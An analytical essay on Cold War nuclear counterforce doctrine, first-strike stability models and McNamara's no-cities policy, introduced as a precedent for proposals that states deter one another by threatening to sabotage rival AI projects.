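# Nuclear Counterforce and First-Strike Instability as Precedents for Targeting Rival AI Projects

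## What counterforce is, and why it was judged more dangerous than aiming at cities

Counterforce means targeting an enemy's weapons, bases and command systems, while countervalue means targeting what the enemy values, above all cities and industry. American and Soviet planners chose between the two, or mixed them, throughout the Cold War. Many strategists concluded that plans to hit weapons made nuclear war more likely than plans to hit cities did, because targeting weapons gave both sides a reason to shoot first. Since 2025, some analysts have proposed that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every intellectual task, by threatening to sabotage or bomb rival AI projects. They call this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Like counterforce, it targets capabilities rather than populations, which raises the question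 of whether it carries the same dangers.

An AI project is a state's or company's effort to build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It consists of specialized chips, the data centers that house them, the power supply, the staff, and the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored in files that someone can copy. These differ from missile silos, so whether the worry about nuclear counterforce applies to them depends on what caused it. Strategists in the late 1950s traced the worry to a simple comparison between two losses, a narrower cause than a general feeling that attacks on weapons are provocative.

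### Why exposed weapons invite attack

In this literature, a "first strike" is an attack meant to destroy enough of the enemy's forces to weaken its retaliation. A country that opens a war by dropping a nuclear bomb on one city has used nuclear weapons first but has not carried out a first strike. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survived. A country has assured destruction when it can inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after being struck first.

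Most commentators of the 1950s assumed that any two nuclear powers had this ability automatically. The American journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be folly. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, calculated how many of those bombers would survive. Even if they were kept at ten separate points, in shelters strong enough to stand anywhere outside the bomb crater itself, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack that the Russians could direct at it. Deterrence therefore depends on the force that would be left after an attack, not its size beforehand. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory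 force must clear to deter an attack: it must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defenses, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters and dispersal.

Concentrating bombers on one base made them even less likely to survive an attack. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a single Soviet missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars might destroy it. After allowing for missiles that missed or failed, Wohlstetter estimated that the cost ratio favored the attacker by ten to one or better.

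Wohlstetter went on to argue that vulnerable weapons can be worse than useless. The United States was then preparing to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, close to the Soviet Union and, if press reports were right, without bomb-resistant shelters. They were unlikely to survive an attack, so they added little to retaliation, but if fired first they could do great harm to Soviet forces on the ground. Wohlstetter thought a Soviet planner would see that the missiles made sense only for a surprise attack and conclude, wrongly in the case of a democracy, that their owners intended to launch one. The missiles would therefore tend to provoke the war they were there to prevent. If both sides had such forces, he wrote, the situation would resemble a gun duel in the old West, where only the one who shoots first has a reasonable hope of surviving.

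Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes on deterrence, gives a precedent from before the nuclear age. In the months before Japan entered World War II, the US military parked its B-17 bombers wing tip to wing tip, which kept the taxiways clear for a quick departure. American officers hoped the bombers would make Japan hesitate. But parking them so close together also made them an excellent target, and Japan attacked them on the ground.

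### The two costs

Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked with RAND, supplied the theory in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), which asked whether two rational players, neither of whom wants a war, could still end up in one because of what each expects of the other. He reprinted the analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. In the later edition (Schelling, 1980), it opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

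A bare version of the problem shows what weapons have to do with it. Suppose a leader must decide tonight whether to strike or to wait. Write L1 for the cost to her country if it strikes first, which is the damage done by whatever the enemy has left. Write L2 for the cost if the enemy strikes first, and let peace cost nothing. She gives the enemy a probability p of attacking. If she waits, her expected cost is p × L2, because with probability 1 − p nothing happens. If she strikes, she pays L1 whatever the enemy had in mind. Striking is the cheaper course when p × L2 is greater than L1, which is to say when

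p > L1 / L2.

The following numbers are purely illustrative, with the loss from being struck first set at 100. If the two countries can hit only each other's cities, striking first spares the attacker very little, because the enemy's missiles are all still in place. L1, the loss from striking first, is perhaps 90, so the leader should hold back unless she is more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. If the two countries can hit each other's weapons, a first strike destroys many of the weapons the enemy would have used to retaliate. L1 then falls to 40, and the threshold for striking falls to 40 percent.

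If she thinks an ambiguous radar warning is as likely true as false, waiting has an expected loss of 50. Striking has an expected loss of 90 under city-targeting, so she waits, but only 40 under counterforce, so she strikes. The two cases differ only in the weapons, not in her character, her aims or the evidence on the radar screen.

Schelling's own condition includes this one as a special case. He compared the odds of an enemy attack, p/(1 − p), with the loss from mistakenly attacking divided by the loss from mistakenly holding back. In the simple version, attacking an enemy who would have stayed quiet brings a loss of L1. Holding back when the enemy attacks brings a loss of L2 instead of L1, so the mistake adds L2 − L1. The condition for attacking is then p/(1 − p) > L1/(L2 − L1), which simplifies to p > L1/L2, the same threshold as before.

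The threshold in the formula depends on the ratio of the costs, not on how terrible war is, so making every weapon ten times as destructive doesn't change it. Raising L1 alone, which means making retaliation more dreadful, makes peace safer. Both results are counterintuitive. Schelling argued that if it is sensible to protect retaliatory weapons so that more of them survive, people should also welcome an increase in the killing power of the ones that do. He quoted his colleague Bernard Brodie, who had suggested that deterrence might call even for "super-dirty bombs."

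The formula also separates two motives that people often confuse in ordinary speech. A preemptive attack is made in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. This is the case above, in which the decision depends on p. A preventive attack is made because the enemy is expected to be stronger later, so we can no longer assume that peace brings no losses. Wohlstetter recognized that Soviet leaders might one day face disastrous defeat in a war at their borders, or the loss of allied states with revolt spreading to Russia itself, and that striking first could then look like the smaller risk. Let W be the loss from waiting even if no attack comes. The threshold becomes (L1 − W)/(L2 − W). With counterforce weapons and the same illustrative losses, a W of 20 lowers the threshold from 40 percent to 25, and a W of 40 lowers it to zero, so that the leader should strike even an enemy she believes to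 be entirely peaceful. With city-targeting, a W of 20 lowers the threshold only from 90 percent to 87.5. Counterforce therefore makes preventive attack tempting as well as preemptive attack.

### How fear feeds on fear

The burglar story suggests a spiral in which he thinks that I think that he will shoot, and the danger grows with each step. Schelling tried to model this spiral and found that rational players do not produce it. He valued peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at h, being surprised at −h, and a simultaneous attack at zero. He then assumed a known probability that each side would attack when it should not, because its leaders are irrational, because someone launches the force by mistake, or because the model has the payoffs wrong and that side actually prefers a surprise attack to peace. Peace holds if that probability is below 1 − h for both players.

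With h at one half, the limit is 50 percent. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, waiting is worth 0.64 to each player and attacking only 0.4, so both wait, and thinking about the other's fears adds nothing to the danger. At 80 percent each, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The danger either stays at its original size or becomes certain war, with no middle region in which anxiety gradually magnifies a small risk into a larger one.

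That is more reassuring than the burglar story, but also more fragile, because one unreliable player is enough to make both attack. If one player's probability of attacking irrationally is 80 percent and the other's is 20, the more reliable player has to attack in self-defense, and the less reliable one, knowing this, attacks too. The limit also depends on the payoff from surprise. At h = 0.9, a 10 percent chance of irrational attack is enough to make both players attack. Weapons that improve a surprise attack therefore reduce the risk of irrational attack that two countries can tolerate from each other.

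Schelling did find one way that fear can build gradually, through the warning system. Radar operators can mistake bombers for seagulls or seagulls for bombers, and for a given equipment budget, a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. Leaders who come to think an attack is more likely will reasonably tell their operators to demand less proof before sounding the alarm, which raises the chance that the leaders will attack because of a false alarm. The other side's leaders notice, grow more worried and usually loosen their own rule. Each step is rational, but both countries end up worse off, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. In Schelling's model, if both sides are equally unlikely to attack unprovoked, and a surprise attack is worth no more to them than peace, they would do best to agree to have no warning systems at all. He did not think such agreements would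 be easy to enforce, because the danger depends on how long an officer will wait to be sure, which no inspector can see.

A commander whose missiles can survive an attack has time to check whether an apparent attack is only a flock of birds, but he can't wait if his missiles would be destroyed within twenty minutes. Strategists use the term "use-or-lose pressure" for the incentive to use a capability early because it may be destroyed if held back. An enemy creates this pressure by acquiring the means to destroy the capability, whether or not he intends to do so.

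Schelling also argued, against most military instinct, that a country can gain by making its own forces visibly worse at surprise attack. He compared rival countries to business partners who do not quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. For the same reason, a rich country might do well to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system.

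### Weapons that hurt people and weapons that hunt missiles

The preference for aiming at cities follows from this, strange as it is. Schelling called a weapon that can hurt only people and cannot damage the other side's striking force "profoundly defensive," because its owner gains nothing by using it early. A weapon built to destroy missiles and bombers loses most of its value once they have been launched, so its owner has a strong reason to use it early. The enemy can work this out and therefore has a reason to strike even sooner. Schelling called these "strike-first" weapons and regarded deploying them as a tacit declaration that one expects to strike first.

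He compared the stable balance to the old custom of exchanging hostages, in which rulers who did not trust each other handed over family members as a pledge. Nuclear missiles let each side hold the other's population hostage while those people stay at home. The arrangement works only if neither side can rescue its hostages, either by shooting down the enemy's weapons after launch or by destroying them on the ground. Damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy can inflict by destroying its weapons or defending against them, is an attempt at that rescue.

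Accepting this reverses several conclusions. A half-reliable air defense of Chicago is a poor investment, but a defense that guarantees the survival of a large part of the bomber force may be enough to deter an attack. Missile submarines that nobody can find are good news even when they belong to the enemy, because a rival who feels safe from a first strike has one less motive for launching his own. Schelling accepted that the US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect Soviet submarines, but hoped it would fail.

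Glasser, in *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990*, uses the term "crisis instability" for incentives to strike first in a crisis. The opposite condition, in which neither side gains much by striking first, is more commonly called first-strike stability. RAND analysts later quantified it. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) weighed for each superpower the cost of striking first against the potential cost of waiting and risking an enemy first strike, which is the comparison of L1 with L2. Like Schelling, they defined stability in terms of perception, so that it exists if neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler then developed the full method in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989).

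Their index takes the ratio of the two costs for each side and multiplies the ratios together. With the earlier illustrative figures, two countries that can hit only cities score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, while two that can hit each other's weapons score 0.16. If only one has counterforce weapons, the score is 0.36, which fits Schelling's finding that one side's temptation endangers both.

The hard part is estimating how bad a war would be for each side. In these models, each additional warhead does less damage than the last. If a country has about 1,000 targets of value, n arriving warheads destroy roughly 1 − e^(−n/1000) of them. Some versions add a penalty for whatever the attacker leaves standing on the other side, weighted by how much the attacker's leaders care about hurting the enemy relative to sparing their own country.

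The curve explains why Kent and colleagues concluded that reductions alone do little for stability and may harm it, a finding that surprised many supporters of arms control. Suppose each side has 10,000 warheads and a first strike can destroy nine-tenths of the other side's. The remaining 1,000 destroy 63 percent of the attacker's targets, while a country that takes a full attack of 10,000 loses practically everything. The ratio of the damage from striking first to the damage from being struck first is therefore about 0.63. If both arsenals are cut to 2,000 and remain equally vulnerable, the 200 surviving warheads destroy only 18 percent of the attacker's targets, but a full first strike still destroys 86 percent of the victim's, so the ratio drops to 0.21. This calculation leaves out the warheads an attacker would use up on the enemy's weapons. Kent and colleagues argued that the type and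 basing of forces matter more than their number, and they wanted any cuts tied to safer basing.

They also judged that the superpowers' forces of 1988 showed no undue instability. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, went further and called that stability robust, but warned that nationwide missile defenses deployed against the other side's offensive forces would generally erode it. Such defenses can lower L1 because a shield that could not stop a full attack might still work well against the few missiles left after a first strike. It would then reduce the harm a country suffers when it strikes first more than the harm it suffers when it is struck first. The finding of stability deserves as much weight as the warning about defenses. Both superpowers had by then spent two decades building accurate weapons aimed at each other's forces, yet analysts looking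 for first-strike incentives found only weak ones. Counterforce weapons lower L1 only to the extent that they can reach the weapons that would otherwise retaliate, and in 1988 a great many warheads were at sea, where they were hard to reach.

### Several warheads on one missile

Land-based missiles, by contrast, became a problem because of an innovation that Schelling's early work did not anticipate. In 1960 he had argued that large numbers of missiles on both sides were safer than small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker must destroy half of them, which takes about 200 shots. If the defender has 400, the attacker must destroy three-quarters, which takes two shots at each missile, or about 800 in total. If the defender has 800, the attacker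 needs three shots at each, or about 2,400. The number of shots needed thus grows much faster than the force under attack, so neither side needs to panic about falling a little behind.

The calculation assumes one warhead per missile. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at its own target, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. An attacker with such missiles needs the same number of warheads but far fewer missiles to deliver them, as the last column shows for missiles with ten warheads.

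| Missiles the defender owns | Shots needed to leave only 100 (Schelling) | Attacking missiles with one warhead | Attacking missiles with ten warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 200 | 200 | 20 |
| 400 | about 800 | 800 | 80 |
| 800 | about 2,400 | 2,400 | 240 |

An attacker with single-warhead missiles needs three times as many missiles as the defender to disarm a force of 800. With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker needs less than a third as many as the defender, so having a large force no longer protects the defender.

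A simplified example shows how this affects the incentive to strike first. Suppose two warheads aimed at a silo, the hardened underground tube that holds a missile, are certain to destroy it. In reality, the odds depend on the warheads' accuracy and yield and on the silo's hardness. Under this assumption, destroying 100 silos takes 200 warheads, which could be carried by 200 missiles with one warhead each or 20 missiles with ten each.

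If each side has 100 single-warhead missiles and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo, the side that shoots first can fire everything it has and destroy only 50 silos. It then has no missiles left, while its enemy has 50. If each missile carries ten warheads instead, the side that shoots first can destroy all 100 of the enemy's missiles with 20 of its own. It still has 80 missiles, with 800 warheads, to threaten whatever it likes. Both countries know this, and either could be the one that strikes first or the one that is struck, so each has reason to be afraid even if neither is aggressive.

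A missile that carries many warheads is a powerful weapon, but also an attractive target. An attacker who uses two warheads to destroy a single-warhead missile uses up more warheads than the enemy loses, whereas the same two warheads could destroy ten on a ten-warhead missile. Such a missile concentrates striking power in one place, as Wohlstetter's bomber base did with half a billion dollars' worth, but it can hit Moscow or Omaha in half an hour. The Soviet SS-18 and the American MX each carried up to ten warheads, and both stood in fixed silos.

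If the two sides had had only silos, L1/L2 would have been much lower. Submarines at sea and bombers that could take off on warning kept L1 high for both countries, so an analysis could reach alarming results about the silos and still find the forces as a whole reassuring.

### The case for aiming at weapons

Most people who favored counterforce knew the argument about striking first. Herman Kahn, who spent more than a decade at RAND studying how weapons and strategy affect each other, accepted its premise. The Hudson Institute, which he later co-founded, quotes him as saying that in most situations short of automatic mutual annihilation there will be an advantage in striking first. Kahn considered this a fact of nuclear war that a country had to prepare for, and he did not think that leaving its own population exposed would change it.

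The strongest argument for counterforce was credibility. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, and NATO doubted that it could stop a Soviet invasion with conventional forces alone. If the only nuclear option was to destroy Soviet cities, an American president would have to give up New York and Chicago to defend Hamburg. Wohlstetter noted in 1958 that Europeans had begun to doubt that he would. A president who could destroy most Soviet weapons first would risk much less, so his promise would be easier to believe. Kahn considered deterring an attack on allies a separate task from deterring an attack on the United States, and thought that it required a believable ability to strike first.

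A low L1 makes a promise to go to war on an ally's behalf believable, but it also makes a crisis quicker to escalate to war. The advocates and the critics were both describing L1, and a government could not lower it to reassure West Germany without the Soviet Union noticing.

The other major argument for counterforce was that it could limit damage. If deterrence failed through an accident or a miscalculation, destroying enemy weapons before launch could matter a great deal. Even Wohlstetter, who had warned about provocative missiles, made this argument. A war that began by accident might open with a ragged attack that left much of the Soviet force on the ground. Striking that force, combined with air defense and shelters, might then make the difference between 50 million American survivors and 120 million, and he thought it wrong to dismiss that difference. Kahn became known for such comparisons.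 His tables of postwar conditions ranged from 2 million dead to 160 million, and he insisted that these outcomes were meaningfully different. In a 1980 essay titled "Victory Is Possible," Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued that strikes on Soviet forces and leadership, together with civil defense and missile defense, might hold American deaths to about 20 million. They also argued that a president could not rationally carry out a threat without a plan for winning.

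Air Force opinion was similar. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 Air & Space Forces Magazine article that draws on Wohlstetter's paper of the same title, argued that deterrent strength had to be overwhelming. It said that bombers that survived a surprise attack only to kill Soviet citizens in a suicidal act of revenge would decide nothing, however many they killed. It agreed with Wohlstetter that what matters is the force left after an attack, but argued that this force had to be able to win.

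The moral argument for counterforce has held up better than the casualty estimates. Assured destruction is a plan to kill tens of millions of people who have no say in their government's decisions. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, and a strategy aimed at missiles and airfields at least does not target them. How many it would spare in practice is uncertain, since many bases and command centers are close to cities and fallout drifts.

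Matthew Kroenig's *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) is the fullest recent statement of the case for nuclear superiority. He accepts that nuclear crises are contests of nerve, but adds that the side that would suffer less in a war can run more risk, so superiority helps even if nobody fires. His evidence is a set of twenty crises between nuclear-armed states, in which the state with the larger arsenal got its way more often. He also doubts the use-or-lose argument. A weaker state that fires its missiles for fear of losing them brings on the devastation it hoped to avoid, so its leaders have good reason to hold fire. In the notation used here, he is claiming that L1 is always enormous for the weaker side, because the stronger side's retaliation would be. This is a fair objection to the symmetrical version of the argument, but it is less effective against the problem of loosened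 warning rules, in which someone launches on a false warning without having decided to start a war.

### Jervis's reply

Part of the case against damage limitation came from inside the Air Force. In the early 1960s Harold Brown, who ran research and engineering at the Pentagon, asked Kent to study every available means of limiting damage from a Soviet attack, from counterforce strikes and air defense to fallout shelters. According to *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent 2008), the study found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, for less money than the United States had spent. That finding helped shift American policy toward a secure second strike. But it depended on costs at the time, so a cheaper way of finding and destroying missiles would reopen the question.

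Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the more fundamental objection in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). Amadae notes that Jervis grouped Kahn, Gray and Wohlstetter together as believers in "deterrence by denial," the idea that one deters an enemy by being able to defeat his forces. Jervis objected that they treated nuclear war like earlier wars, in which an army had to beat the enemy's army before it could reach the enemy's cities, so military advantage protected people. Once both sides have nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, a side that loses every exchange of missiles can still destroy the other. Jervis thought this mutual vulnerability came from the weapons themselves, so a government could not end it by changing its policy.

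The disagreement is over L1 and L2 in the formula. They represent how bad leaders judge each outcome to be, which a death count doesn't settle. If striking first means 40 million dead and being struck first means 200 million, a planner who counts deaths will compute a threshold of 20 percent. A leader who regards either outcome as the end of her country will put the ratio close to 1 and will hardly ever strike. Kahn insisted that the outcomes differ, and in number of deaths they do. Jervis claimed that no sane government would accept 40 million deaths, and that to change its mind a counterforce strike would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons, since a few dozen surviving warheads are enough to ruin a country.

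Jervis answered the argument about credibility with an idea from Schelling. A threat to let a crisis over Europe get out of hand is easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war deliberately, because leaders do not fully control what happens in a crisis. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope on which a person may slip despite his best efforts, dragging along whoever is roped to him. On this view, troops in Berlin could deter a Soviet move even if everyone expected them to lose, since any fighting there carried some chance of a much larger war. If nuclear threats work this way, having more counterforce weapons does not make a side's threats more believable, and a side does not need that advantage to be believed. The record of past crises has not settled whether Jervis or Kroenig is right. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who studied coercive threats rather than crises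 as such, found that nuclear-armed states were no better than other states at extracting concessions.

Jervis's position also narrows the case against counterforce. If leaders understand that a first strike cannot save them, they have little reason to launch one, and weapons aimed at silos are more a waste of money than a cause of war. The danger that Wohlstetter and Schelling described then arises only if a government thinks it could disarm its rival or, just as bad, thinks its rival is confident of disarming it. Official doctrine matters because it is evidence of these beliefs. If a state announces plans to destroy enemy missiles, buys weapons accurate enough to do it, and explains that this will limit damage to itself, the other side will not interpret that evidence charitably.

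Counterforce still offers the hope of fighting a nuclear war with restraint, by hitting bases and sparing cities. Jervis thought this would require the most cooperation from the enemy just when the enemy was least able to give it. A government that had just lost its missile fields, and perhaps part of its command system, would have to recognize that the attack was limited, keep control of its remaining forces, and choose to spare the attacker's cities. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, had asked the Soviet Union for that kind of cooperation in a 1962 speech.

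## McNamara's no-cities doctrine, 1961–1965

When McNamara took over the Pentagon in January 1961, the United States had a nuclear war plan that gave the Soviet Union no reason to show restraint. The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62) combined the nuclear forces of the Air Force, the Navy and the overseas commands into one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for President Kennedy, explained how planners had narrowed more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations. They grouped these around 1,060 aim points so that a single weapon could destroy several neighboring installations.

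The plan's fourteen options differed only in how long the forces had to prepare. The alert force would launch immediately after a surprise attack, while the entire force would launch if it had at least fourteen hours to prepare.

| Force used | Bombers and missiles | Weapons | Cities attacked | Estimated Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert force | 1,004 | 1,685 | 199 | about 80 million |
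| Full force | 2,244 | 3,267 | 295 | about 108 million |

The city counts and death estimates come from a report that the Joint Chiefs wrote in June 1961, during the Berlin crisis, which Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes. The Chiefs gave the larger toll, 108 million, as 54 percent of a Soviet population of 217 million, although it is only about half. They expected the full force to kill another 104 million people in China and 2.6 million in Poland, where the Soviet Union had air defense sites.

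The plan would have killed all these people without disarming the Soviet Union. The Chiefs estimated that even a preemptive attack would severely damage only 42 percent of Soviet strategic attack forces.

SIOP-62 was already largely a counterforce plan, since about 800 of its roughly 1,000 aim points were military. The Chiefs used this as an argument against sparing cities. They told Kennedy that he could order his forces to leave cities out, but many bases were close to cities and fallout would spread, so the Soviets might not notice the difference. The plan was "designed for execution as a whole," and no one could rework it quickly once it had begun. Most of the weapons might not survive if commanders held them back, so the United States faced use-or-lose pressure of its own.

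Within a week of the briefing, Kennedy had a list of questions sent to General Thomas Power, who ran both the Strategic Air Command and the planning staff in Omaha. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* describes one alleged weakness, that planners could hardly omit a target without causing dangerous confusion.

### Adding choices

That fall, McNamara set out an alternative in a memorandum to Kennedy on the defense budget. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a guide to its published records, he rejected "minimum deterrence," a small force aimed only at cities, because it could neither protect allies nor limit damage if war came. He also rejected a full first-strike capability, which he thought infeasible and likely to speed up the arms race. He proposed that the United States retaliate first against Soviet forces while keeping enough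 weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities.

The Joint Chiefs wrote the no-cities doctrine into their guidance for the next war plan, SIOP-63. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, reconstructs the plan from declassified Air Force histories. The guidance set three tasks: destroying nuclear forces, destroying other military forces, and destroying cities and industry along with the forces and government centers there. The first two tasks excluded targets in urban areas. Planners combined the tasks into five attack options, two for preemptive attack and three for use after the United States had detected a Soviet attack. With further choices about which forces to use, they counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action.

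The plan remained enormously destructive. The guidance required a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to Soviet nuclear sites, which meant assigning several weapons to each. If the president ordered attacks on cities, the guidance required significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest cities of the Soviet Union and China. Planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

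SIOP-63 took effect on August 1, 1962, according to a Joint Chiefs telegram quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. McNamara had therefore announced the doctrine while SIOP-62 was still in force.

### Athens and Ann Arbor

McNamara first explained the doctrine to America's allies in a classified speech at a ministerial meeting in Athens, held May 4–6 (NATO, 1962). In June he gave a public version at the University of Michigan's commencement in Ann Arbor. The exact day is uncertain. *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (McNamara, 1962), a reprint in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives June 9, some accounts give June 16, and *"No Cities" Speech by Sec. of Defense McNamara* (McNamara, 1962), an online copy, gives July 9. The State Department history places the speech in June, which rules out July 9.

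In the Ann Arbor text, which also appears as *The No-Cities Doctrine* (McNamara, 1962), McNamara said that if a major attack on NATO led to nuclear war, the main objective should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population." He qualified this with "to the extent feasible." He said the United States would keep enough weapons in reserve, even after a massive surprise attack, to destroy Soviet society if driven to it, and argued that this gave an opponent the strongest imaginable incentive to spare American cities.

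The no-cities doctrine extended Schelling's exchange of hostages into the war itself. A hostage has bargaining value only while alive, so the United States had to leave Soviet cities standing to keep threatening them.

An illustrative calculation shows what the Soviet Union would gain by sparing American cities. Suppose a Soviet leader puts the loss of all his cities at 100. Under SIOP-62, he loses 100 whether or not he spares American cities, so he gains nothing by sparing them. Under the no-cities doctrine, if he spares them, the United States attacks only his military bases, and he loses perhaps 30 through fallout and stray blast. If he attacks them, he loses the full 100, so sparing them saves him 70. But if there is an even chance that the Americans will lose control of their forces and destroy his cities anyway, his expected loss when he spares American cities rises to 65, and he saves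 only 35.

The Omaha planners doubted both parts of this bargain. According to Burr, they thought nobody could know whether the Soviets would accept McNamara's reasoning. They also expected an attack to wreck the communications needed for central control, leaving field commanders to improvise with whatever weapons they had. Those commanders already had authority to fire in such circumstances. An Air Force general expressed similar doubts to the journalist Stewart Alsop, saying that controlling the weapons so finely was like playing a Beethoven sonata with one hand tied and the other in a boxing glove. Alsop was writing an article about McNamara for the Saturday Evening Post, which Grogan (1962), a CIA official, passed on to the agency's deputy director.

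Even if an attack spared cities, fallout could have killed many of the people in them. A warhead has to explode at ground level to destroy a buried missile, and ground bursts produce the most fallout. Alsop reported estimates that fallout alone might kill more than 70 million Americans in a no-cities war, well over a third of the population. Pentagon studies suggested that a serious shelter program might reduce the toll to about one American in ten. The administration asked for substantial civil defense money, but Congress never approved it.

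In the interview that accompanied Alsop's article, McNamara said that if the Soviets attacked in 1962, they would be unable to strike again, so they would probably fire at bases and cities together. He thought that a war confined to military targets would become more likely once both sides had forces that could survive an attack and retaliate selectively. Alsop summed up McNamara's view of the Soviets acquiring such forces as "the sooner, the better."

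That answer put the doctrine's two purposes in conflict. Limiting damage to the United States meant destroying Soviet weapons before they could be fired, but bargaining over cities required the Soviets to have weapons they could safely hold back. In 1962, a Soviet commander who held his missiles in reserve would have left them for the Americans to destroy. Once he had missiles that could survive an attack, he could wait, but American counterforce strikes could no longer do much to protect American cities.

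### The charge of planning a first strike

Alsop wrote that people in both Russia and the United States had already asked whether McNamara had announced a first-strike doctrine. The suspicion was reasonable, since an attack on Soviet bases protects American cities best if it arrives before the Soviets fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Kennedy in 1961 that the damage to the United States would depend most on whether it acted "in retaliation or preemption."

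McNamara replied that he had meant the opposite. American forces could survive an attack, so the United States was under no pressure to preempt. A civilian strategist at the Pentagon told Alsop that destroying a large part of the Soviet force was not enough. Even if a first strike knocked out nine-tenths of it, Alsop explained, the rest could still destroy the major cities of Europe and America. The Joint Chiefs' classified estimate was 42 percent, far below nine-tenths, which supports McNamara's claim that a disarming strike made no sense.

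The plans were less reassuring than McNamara's statement about his intentions. Burr (2001) reports in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* that Kennedy and senior White House officials briefly considered a limited first strike on Soviet military targets in case the Berlin crisis of 1961 turned violent. Both SIOP-62 and SIOP-63 included preemptive options. The official definition of preemption required "unequivocal strategic warning" of a coming attack on the United States or its allies, but Soviet leaders could not know how much evidence an American president would accept as unequivocal.

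In later interviews, Soviet generals and defense officials recalled that they had consistently feared an American first strike in a crisis. For years they believed they needed the option to preempt if they detected American preparations. Burr observes that knowing the actual American plan might not have calmed them. The interviews show that the reciprocal fear Schelling described had entered the planning on both sides, even though each side regarded its own option as a response to the other's attack. They do not show that the Ann Arbor speech caused the Soviet fear.

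In September 1963, Kennedy's top officials met to review a study of nuclear war. According to the State Department history, they agreed that an American preemptive strike would be futile. Some in the administration still worried that certain officers, particularly in the Air Force, favored a first strike.

### Allies and missile budgets

The British and French objected for a different reason. Fighting a war by bargaining requires one government to control every weapon on its side, because a single independent attack on Moscow would ruin the bargain. McNamara therefore used the Ann Arbor speech to criticize small national nuclear forces as "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility." Britain had such a force and France was building one. Shapley's *Promise and Power* (1993) describes outrage in London and Paris at what looked like an attempt to take away their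 independent control, and says McNamara had been backing away from the policy almost since he first stated it.

Neither country gave up its weapons. McNamara came to think that allies would keep quarreling with Washington over the American arsenal and its intended uses if they knew little about either. According to *A nuclear education*, a history of the origins of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, he decided that teaching them was in America's interest.

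One of McNamara's arguments against small nuclear forces also applied to the Soviet Union. He warned that if a major power thought a weak and vulnerable force might be used independently, the force would be "inviting a pre-emptive first strike." By late 1962 the Soviet Union had only about 100 long-range missiles in service and had barely begun to move from exposed missiles to hardened ones. By McNamara's reasoning, the stronger side would be tempted to strike such a force first, so Soviet leaders had grounds to worry.

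The Air Force used the doctrine to ask for more missiles. The number of large Soviet cities was fairly stable, but each new Soviet missile gave American planners another target. Pentagon analysts estimated in 1962 that it would take eight Soviet missiles to destroy one American missile in a hardened silo. If the same ratio had applied to American attacks on Soviet silos, every 100 hardened Soviet missiles would have justified 800 more American ones.

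McNamara recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the new land-based type that crews could fire almost immediately. The Air Force proposed 250 or 750 more. Burr (2020) recounts in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* that McNamara refused, arguing that the extra missiles would not "significantly improve the outcome of the war for us." He needed a way to decide how many missiles were enough without raising the number every time the Soviets deployed more.

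### Assured destruction

McNamara's doubts about fighting a nuclear war predated the Ann Arbor speech. He had scribbled on one memorandum that a "worsened relative military position" after such a war meant little to him when each side could destroy the other's civilization. By November 1962 he ranked counterforce below a protected force that could survive any attack and destroy Soviet urban society.

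In September 1963 McNamara told General Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that the United States should be able to kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 percent of Soviet industry. He asked Taylor's staff to assess separately any additional forces for limiting damage, and any for a full first strike if they could show that it was worthwhile and attainable. Burr traces the concept of assured destruction to this conversation. McNamara presented it to President Johnson that December as the ability to inflict such destruction even after a well-executed Soviet surprise attack.

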